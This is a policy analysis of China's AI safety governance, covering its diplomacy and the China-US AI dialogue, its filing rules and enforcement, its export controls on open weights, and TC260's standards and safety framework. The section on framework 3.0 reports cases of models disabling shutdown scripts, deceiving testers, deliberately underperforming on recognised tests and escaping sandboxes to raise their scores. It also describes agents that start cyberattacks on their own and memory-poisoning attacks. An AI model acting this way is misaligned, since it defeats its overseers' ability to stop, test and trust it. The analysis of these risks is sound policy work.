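China's diplomacy on AI has grown more ambitious since the Bletchley summit, where it signed a joint declaration on frontier risks. It sent a much more senior official to the Paris summit, where it was one of more than 60 signatories of a final statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign. That statement was mostly about development, however, and Concordia AI judged that the summit had failed to produce safety protocols as concrete as those from Bletchley and the 2024 summit in Seoul.

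China presented its own programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. Several of its 13 proposals concern safety, including shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise, a framework for exchanging information about threats, emergency response, and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan also calls for more research on making models interpretable. But Concordia AI pointed out that WAIC had issued the plan rather than the central government directly, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

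A year later, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, described a move from principles to institutions and projects. The Chinese activities that Yao links to the plan are mostly open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications for developing countries. Yao presents these as international public goods, and they may be valuable, but they are a different kind of follow-up from shared safety tests.

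At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Official media listed three aims for it: cooperation on innovation, closing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. Safety could fit under the third. In September 2025 a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, suggested at the United Nations that the organisation could complement the UN's work. Xi raised the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, describing the organisation as a place to work together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

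After the top leader repeated the plan, it was fairly certain that China meant to go ahead, but AI Safety in China pointed out that the timeline, leadership and structure were still unknown. In July 2026 Yao still described it as a proposal, and called it a platform for the Global South. The Straits Times has since reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably this one, so recruitment seems to have begun.

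Chinese diplomats want the UN to remain the main channel for international AI governance. The American government opposes this outright, and at the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of it. This makes it hard to judge how serious China's offers are, because a government risks little by proposing mutual inspection of safety tests when it expects its main rival to refuse.

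Chinese experts have sometimes gone much further than officials. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed in a report international emergency protocols that would include suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, which had about 40 contributors. Concordia AI thought it might influence the CAC because the two bodies are close. Concordia AI also noted that readouts from the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

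### The dialogue with Washington

Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. In autumn 2025, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in South Korea that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI. The American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up.

On 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, a commerce ministry spokesperson announced that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held AI talks before, but not under this trade mechanism. The forum matters because trade negotiators can exchange concessions, and China has long wanted relief from American controls on technology exports.

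Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected a meeting by November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

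China's account matched the U.S. account in substance but used a different name. In *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence", with the "next round" in November. It also announced a channel for AI-related incidents but did not specify which incidents either side would have to report. The phrase "next round" implies that Beijing counted the September trade session as the first.

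In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026), Björn Jerdén of the Swedish National China Centre saw progress on cooperation but no easing of export controls. He thought Xi also wanted the United States to treat China as a great power of equal stature, and that the ceremony of the visit helped with that. A standing dialogue between two AI powers serves the same purpose, regardless of what the officials discuss.

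Three days after the visit, a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to continue its dialogue with the U.S. and restated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

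The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November dialogue appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), by the state-media account 玉渊谭天. Someone involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to discuss specifics in the next round. The article suggested starting with definitions, such as what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It then proposed rules for the incident channel on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

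This is a good list, and the point about definitions is particularly sensible, because a promise to report serious incidents is nearly useless if each government decides alone what is serious. But the list is only a media account's version of the agenda, however well connected the account may be.

On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described overlapping American and Chinese aims. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on the same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the talks so far as technical-level conversations and a "work in progress", with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*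 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xinhua's report of the meeting, says Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It says Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used the American term for Trump's words but "AI" for Xi's, so Beijing wasn't using the new name the leaders may have agreed on in September. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two also disagreed publicly over global rules.

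In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary says the two leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Xinhua report includes Xi's general phrase about human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Beijing may well accept the principle, since its arms control white paper had already called for human control over weapons. But only the US side has described the agreement, so it is safer to treat the details as Washington's understanding.

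It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention a session. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month, in a photo caption beside an opinion piece, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), which proposed that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may think the leaders' conversation met the deadline. That would be generous, since a few sentences between presidents can't settle which model failures to report and how fast.

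### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI and called for slower development. China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, when Guo warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, attacked the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic.

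Guo's complaint was in practice a flat rejection, but it was not a defence of developing AI as fast as possible. Amodei had described the race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and a Chinese spokesperson was unlikely to welcome a safety proposal that cast China as the danger. In a speech at Davos in 2025, the vice premier had warned against unrestrained competition. In Lim's interpretation, Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards.

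Beijing probably also had a material reason to turn down the proposal. A slowdown that kept everyone roughly where they were would preserve the American lead, and Bessent was saying openly that American labs needed to keep it. Even if Chinese officials believed the danger was real, they had reason to doubt that the terms were fair. The proposal also came from a company rather than the American government, and Trump had told reporters around the September summit that the United States might lose its lead if it added new guardrails.

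Guo's reply is therefore weak evidence that China dismisses frontier risk, and better evidence that it will not slow down at an American developer's request.

### Whether the words steer anyone

Events after the plenum suggest that high-level wording steers agencies. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework within two months of the resolution. AI then appeared in the national emergency plan, and Xi's remarks on emergencies led to a guide for companies. Chinese officials and researchers can also use a phrase from the leadership to justify a project, as CICIR researchers did when they predicted five years of work based on a line in a Party document.

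Agency work sometimes came before leaders' statements. The 2024 framework already contained a scenario in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for control, and the 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected that principle to human survival. Xi's statement at WAIC in July 2026 came later, as did the agent guidelines. Premier Li had called for human control in 2025, however, so the ideas did not simply pass from specialists up to leaders. Still, specialists seem to have supplied much of the language that leaders then endorsed. If so, a leader's speech partly confirms work that agencies have already begun.

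People who think the wording mainly serves diplomacy can note that leaders made many of their strongest remarks at Davos, the UN, APEC and WAIC, which all have foreign audiences. The 2025 work report, which sets tasks for Chinese officials, did not address AI safety. Talk of safety and shared benefits presents China as a responsible power at a time when Washington rejects global rules, and it appeals to developing countries that resent American export controls. The Action Plan fits this explanation well, since it made extensive international promises without assigning any domestic tasks.

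But the emergency plan and the Politburo's study session were meant for Chinese officials, so diplomacy does not explain them. Both explanations can be true, since a government can worry about AI and also want to look more worried than its rival. Judging by the record since 2024, a new phrase from the top leadership is decent evidence that some agency will soon produce something on AI safety, but much weaker evidence that the result will deal with frontier risk, because agencies have tended to apply broad instructions to the problems they already work on.

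The incident channel with Washington could test this. If China agrees to report cases in which a model escapes its developer's control, a Chinese agency will have to collect those reports from companies. TC260's emergency guide already has companies notify regulators of serious incidents, but it doesn't list loss of control as one. Adding it would be a small change to a technical document, but outside monitors would learn more from that change than from another speech about human control.

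## Binding rules and the record of their enforcement

Most of China's legal requirements for AI developers apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China. Few binding rules cover training and internal use. Rules for sending model weights abroad are newer, and most exist only in a draft from October 2026.

### The 2023 measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for what its service generates, as if the company had produced the content itself. The provider must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for training on personal information. It must also uphold "core socialist values" and act against discrimination. A provider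 that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

Bomb-making instructions would presumably count as illegal content. But the measures don't require a provider to find out how much its model could help a skilled attacker, or whether its staff could still shut the system down if it misbehaved.

The penalties are mild. Article 21 refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections or suspend the service. The April 2023 draft had included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the agencies dropped them.

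### Taking a chatbot through filing

Article 17 requires a safety assessment and filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could shape what many people think or help them organise. A chatbot that is open to the public in China and can discuss any subject fits that description.

The company first samples its training data for illegal material, asks the model a bank of questions and checks the answers against the pass marks in TC260's standard. It submits the results to its provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials review the file and usually try the model themselves, then send the file to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and can ask for changes.

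If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list, and the chatbot can launch. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's information page, according to the CAC's latest announcement of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A second company that builds a travel assistant on the same model through an API only has to register the app with its local cyberspace office and display the same details.

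The filing procedure works much like licensing, despite its name. Baidu gave invited users access to its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. Baidu had strong commercial reasons to open sooner, so the delay is good evidence that the state can hold back a launch.

### What filing does not reach

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it for months in its own coding and research without filing anything. The exemption makes sense if the main concern is what the public reads, but it leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a model could get around its restrictions inside the developer's own network long before a product launches.

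The exemption also covers a developer that publishes weights without running a public service in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others also run chatbots there, so the CAC sees some version of their main models. But the CAC clears a complete service, including the keyword lists and filters around the model, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those lists or filters.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, legal scholars and industry experts wrote that, to encourage innovation, China regulates service providers but exempts research and the open release of models, AI Safety in China reported. The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They nevertheless recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because misuse of open ones could create "extreme risks", and urged Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety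 measures.

One newer regulation does apply before launch. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued final rules on AI ethics review, which require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", and AI Safety in China noted that the final text dropped this qualification. A committee could in principle question a dangerous training run, but it belongs either to the organisation whose project it is judging or to a service centre that the organisation has chosen. Much also depends on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write.

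### What the register shows

The CAC publishes new totals every two months. The financial outlet Yicai reported the two sets of figures before the latest one in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New services filed | New apps registered | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
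| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings have been steady, while registrations of apps built on other companies' models have more than tripled. A growing share of the services the Chinese public uses therefore goes through local offices and the shorter procedure. The newest batch of filings includes three services that run directly on the phone and one that imitates a human companion.

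The totals are weak evidence about safety because the CAC doesn't publish how many applicants it rejected, what changes it requested or how the applicants' models scored. Each total is exactly the previous one plus the new entries, so either no service was removed in those four months or the CAC doesn't subtract removals. Outsiders can't tell from the register whether a total of 1,245 reflects a demanding regulator that sends most applicants back several times or one that approves nearly everything.

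### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with a mark that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video. They must also add a hidden label to the file, recording that AI made the content and which provider was responsible. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. The rules also forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously. These measures help against fraud and fake news provided the software that made the content adds the labels, but a person running a downloaded model at home can leave them out.

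China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added a clause on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, but developers have no new duties. AI Safety in China pointed out that the clause is in a chapter on government support for cybersecurity and mentions no specific risk, not even the use of AI in cyberattacks. Its main use is probably as a basis in national law that later regulations can cite.

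The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, are much more specific. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" but not to tutoring bots or office assistants, which the December 2025 draft might have covered. Providers must offer different modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, as well as content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or feel extreme emotions.

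Regulators dropped a draft requirement that a human employee take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. Under the final text, the provider is to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service with millions of users could hardly have staffed the original version, but the new wording leaves the company to decide which measures are necessary.

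### Penalties and campaigns

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns, in which officials across the country target one kind of abuse for a few months. In April 2025 it opened a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted apps that had skipped filing, tools that undress people in photographs or clone faces and voices without consent, poor control of training data, and missing labels. In June the CAC said officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. The second phase covered rumours, impersonation, sexual content and harm to minors.

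These are big numbers, but "dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to a shutdown, and the CAC gave no breakdown by type of violation. The cases made public suggest fairly light punishment. In 2024, for example, after an AI writing website generated banned content, a district office in Chongqing warned its operator and suspended the writing tool for 15 days.

Labelling has since become the main focus of enforcement. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026), a guide for foreign businesses, says that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, so enforcement has reached large companies as well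 as small websites.

None of these known cases concerned frontier risks, such as releasing a model that could help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, or losing control of an agent. Regulators are not necessarily indifferent to these risks. In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. But officials can only punish a breach of a rule, and no binding Chinese rule limits dangerous capabilities. Enforcement campaigns also suit harms that officials can find by browsing an app store, which wouldn't reveal a model's ability to design pathogens.

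### Liability in the courts

A person harmed by AI can also sue. Yablonskaya explains that the Supreme People's Court's new opinion on AI takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. If a chatbot's dangerous medical advice injures someone, the provider is liable only if it was at fault, for instance by neglecting a precaution it should have taken.

According to the court's commentary, companies should take more precautions with more autonomous systems. A chatbot user can read an answer before acting on it, but someone who gives an agent a password may discover a mistake only after the money is gone. The court is stricter about AI with a body, such as robots.

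Liability gives companies a financial reason to make agents safer, even when no regulator has noticed a problem. It is much less useful against the worst frontier risks. To sue, a victim must trace the harm to a defendant, but someone who removed the safeguards from a downloaded model may be impossible to find, and the original developer could blame that person. If a catastrophe were large enough, no company could pay the damages.

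### The argument over an AI law

A general AI law could fill some of these gaps, and three groups of scholars have each drafted one. The first two drafts, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, run to about 30 pages each. Ng noted that both set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size while exempting open-source AI. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University published the third, a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations.

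The Nanjing draft prohibits some uses of AI, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It lists others as high-risk, including uses in critical infrastructure, courts, schools and hospitals. Neither list includes loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's summary. The draft also restricts the state's use of AI.

Zhou Hui, who led the Academy's draft, has made the strongest case for moving quickly. In an essay covered by Concordia AI, Zhou called the existing rules fragmented, with weak implementation and unclear authority, and rejected developing AI first and regulating it later. Zhou also wanted a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions set by law. This power would matter a great deal because it would apply to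 development, which filing doesn't cover.

Opponents say a single statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Two articles in state media made this argument in April 2026, and one said conditions for unified legislation were "not ripe". Zhang Linghan, who led the second group, takes a position in between. Concordia AI reported that when the legislature's plans became vaguer in 2025, Zhang wrote in Party and legal newspapers that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. Zhang argued that lawmakers could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as the one on road traffic. The Cybersecurity Law clause is an example of this method, and it adds no new duties, which shows that the method can produce little.

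In early November 2026, the government's economic planners announced broader plans to legislate on data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important AI applications, and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, says that the plans are partly a response to the possibility of AI escaping human control and would probably affect DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Standards that begin at development could cover the months before a launch. But the planners gave no timetable, and China first announced an AI law in 2023.

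### Export controls and open weights

The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover technology leaving China, which the rules on public services do not. The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to an existing list. Xinhua reported that exports of 14 of them would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 restricted, requiring a licence. The prohibited technologies include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which defenders also use, would only be restricted.

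For a model that contains restricted technology, the treatment depends on how it reaches people abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | No export licence |
| A light version that runs on the user's device | No export licence |
| Open release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
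| Other local deployment abroad | Within the controls, without a general promise of automatic licensing |

The ministry calls automatic licensing *ji bao ji chu* (即报即出), roughly "declare it and it can go". Under the draft, a developer that wants to publish its weights would have to tell the government, which would have little chance to object. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. That seems right, because once the system exists, the ministry could replace automatic licences with ordinary ones without creating a new procedure.

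The prohibited category is harder to interpret, because an automatic licence cannot allow the export of a prohibited technology. Any strong coding model can write some malicious software. If the ban covered such models, it would be the first Chinese rule to stop their open release because of the danger of misuse. If it covers only tools built to produce malicious software, it will hardly affect open models. The narrower reading is more likely. In iFeng's transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters, the spokesperson called the list "precise and limited" and said that most entries had specific technical thresholds.

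Safety is clearly one motive, since the spokesperson mentioned the risks of proliferation and loss of control as well as the misuse of AI-written malware. But the ministry also promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for preventing harm, because an outdated malware generator can still do damage. In July, according to a Reuters report cited by AsiaOne, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions could serve either safety or commercial aims.

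Beijing also has good reasons to leave open models alone. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* lists several, including goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and the attention that helps start-ups attract money and staff. American chip controls are another reason, because a company short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Releasing the weights lets other people run the model on their own hardware. The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang report that 29 countries signed up as founding members in July 2026.

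Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but the registration requirement stays in force until the final list takes effect. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce that introduced the controls, requires exporters to register if they sell a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let it pass to a foreign owner. They must state the recipient, the country and the intended use. A company selling a model to a foreign bank can provide these details, but one that posts its weights on Hugging Face can't name every recipient because anyone may download them. It is therefore unclear what DeepSeek and MiniMax entered when they registered their open releases.

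## Technical standards and the national safety framework

China's binding rules require a company to assess its chatbot before launch, but they set no limit on how many bad answers it may give. That limit appears in formally voluntary documents from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers frontier risks at much greater length but has no test that anyone must pass.

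### From research report to national standard

A national standard on AI usually begins with specialists from TC260's member institutions, who study a technology, list what can go wrong and propose standards. The committee chooses which proposals to pursue, invites companies and institutes to help draft each standard, and releases the draft for public comment. After revisions and an expert review, the Standardization Administration of China approves the text and publishes it with a start date. The whole process commonly takes more than a year.

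For urgent matters, TC260's secretariat has a quicker option: it can issue a "practice guide", which explains standards and how to apply them, without the national body's approval. Many organisations help write these guides. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) ("Security guidelines for AI applications: general principles"), a consultation draft, credits information centres under the health, education and emergency authorities, two large state banks, and companies including Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. When the agent program OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing it safely, as AI Safety in China reported.

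Standards can also start outside the committee. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the state radio broadcaster's website, 央广网, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry bodies can bring security firms and their customers together to write group standards. Some of these later become industry or national standards.

A standard's code shows whether it is formally mandatory or recommended. "GB", short for *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks a mandatory standard, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, such as the one for generative AI services.

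A recommended standard becomes obligatory in practice when officials use it to judge applications, as they do during filing. A company could try another way to prove that its chatbot is safe, but it would have to persuade officials who already have a checklist, and its competitors could launch in the meantime.

### What a chatbot has to pass

TC260 published its basic security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document in February 2024 and released a draft national standard that May. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in spring 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

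Both versions sort the 31 risks into five groups. The company's bank of at least 2,000 test questions must cover every language the service supports, according to the China Media Project. The more detailed figures below come from the 2024 document, which CSET translated.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
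| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
| Unreliability in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medicine or critical infrastructure | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

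The company then takes random samples of its training data and its test questions and checks the results.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
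| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. A developer therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in a way officials accept, which is harder than blocking keywords.

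Three of the standard's 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. Counting the whole "core socialist values" group raises the total to eight, about a quarter of the list, but that group includes terrorism and obscenity, which many other countries also restrict. The standard gives the group extra weight by requiring a company's list of blocked keywords to have at least 200 entries for each risk in the group, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions a model should refuse also come only from these two groups.

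The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An examiner could perhaps put bomb-making instructions under terrorism or the catch-all for other illegal content.

Adding frontier risks to the list would not be enough, because the 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole. With a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks and still score about 90%. If TC260 added 20 questions on biological weapons, a model that helped with all 20 would lose only one percentage point. The score would not show this problem, though officials might notice it when they tried the model themselves.

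An average score is reasonable for everyday faults, since no chatbot answers everything well. Severe risks need separate pass marks, and probably testers who know the subject. Ng's proposal to add a biological weapons test to the self-assessment could work, but only if the scoring also changes.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts the risks of AI into types, matches them with technical measures, and recommends policies for government and industry. The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024, the second version on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on Xinhua's website, the CAC guided the work on the third version, and the CAC's technical centre helped draft it.

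| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An extreme future scenario | A governing principle, with emergency stop mechanisms | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping test environments |
| Misuse | Recognition that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge; removal of sensitive training data | A section on cyberattacks, including attacks that agents start themselves |
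| Open weights | Little discussion | Defects that spread to derived models; criminals training malicious models | Safeguards that users can remove; no way to repair every copy |
| Agents | Little attention | Part of the reason for the update | A separate risk section and an appendix on risk management |

The biggest change is in how the framework treats loss of control. The first version, from 2024, described it as a distant possibility in which AI might develop self-awareness and escape human control. Geopolitechs compared that version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

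The second version of the framework has a new appendix that puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI, according to the Carnegie analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Under the appendix, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop a system in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

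TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists uncontrolled behaviour with hallucination among the ordinary defects of models. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system privileges without permission, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. A text box describes cases that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

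TC260 cites cases of models evading shutdown, so it can hardly treat loss of control as hypothetical. That fits poorly with CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of the risk less than ten months earlier, though the two bodies don't directly contradict each other because TC260 hasn't published a competing ranking.

In the preface, TC260 also calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. It asks whether the technology's pace and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. A few paragraphs later, it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and asks regulators to tolerate mistakes by allowing new products to be tested under official supervision in sandboxes. TC260 doesn't seem to regard its concern about self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

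The second version covered weapons in more detail than any other kind of misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how governments could prepare for AI disasters, notes that the framework recognises both weapons misuse and loss of control as possible causes of catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer found that the 2025 text warned of extremists using AI to obtain nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, and proposed keeping sensitive material in those fields out of the training data. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals but can't so easily add knowledge it never had. It is also difficult, because much of the same knowledge is useful in medicine and industry.

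In 2026 TC260 devoted a separate, detailed section to cyberattacks. It warned that people with little skill can now direct complex attacks in plain language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt. It also described agents that start an attack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. This risk combines misuse and loss of control. The person giving the task may have no bad intentions, so screening out criminal users wouldn't prevent the attack.

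The second version contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They were unimpressed by its remedy, which was to better assess how security flaws spread from one model to another. A year later, TC260 described the problem more precisely, explaining that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't update every copy. TC260 also criticised closed models, because their safety rules are opaque and outsiders struggle to audit them. Both criticisms are fair, though the second also suits the Chinese government, which wants the country's open models to succeed.

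The third version names four areas of risk for agents: identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an attacker might steal an agent's credentials, or plant false information in its memory that affects its decisions weeks later. The appendix on managing these risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese text. Robots and other AI systems with physical bodies have a separate section, because a hallucination in a surgical robot can injure someone.

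All three versions are voluntary, so TC260's recommendation of an emergency stop, for example, does not oblige companies to install one. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the newest version a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Wen also suggests that companies that adopt the recommendations may find it easier to win users' trust.

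Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, told 央广网 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described a system with three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. The filing process already includes self-assessment and part of the regulatory layer.

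### How much of the framework becomes a standard

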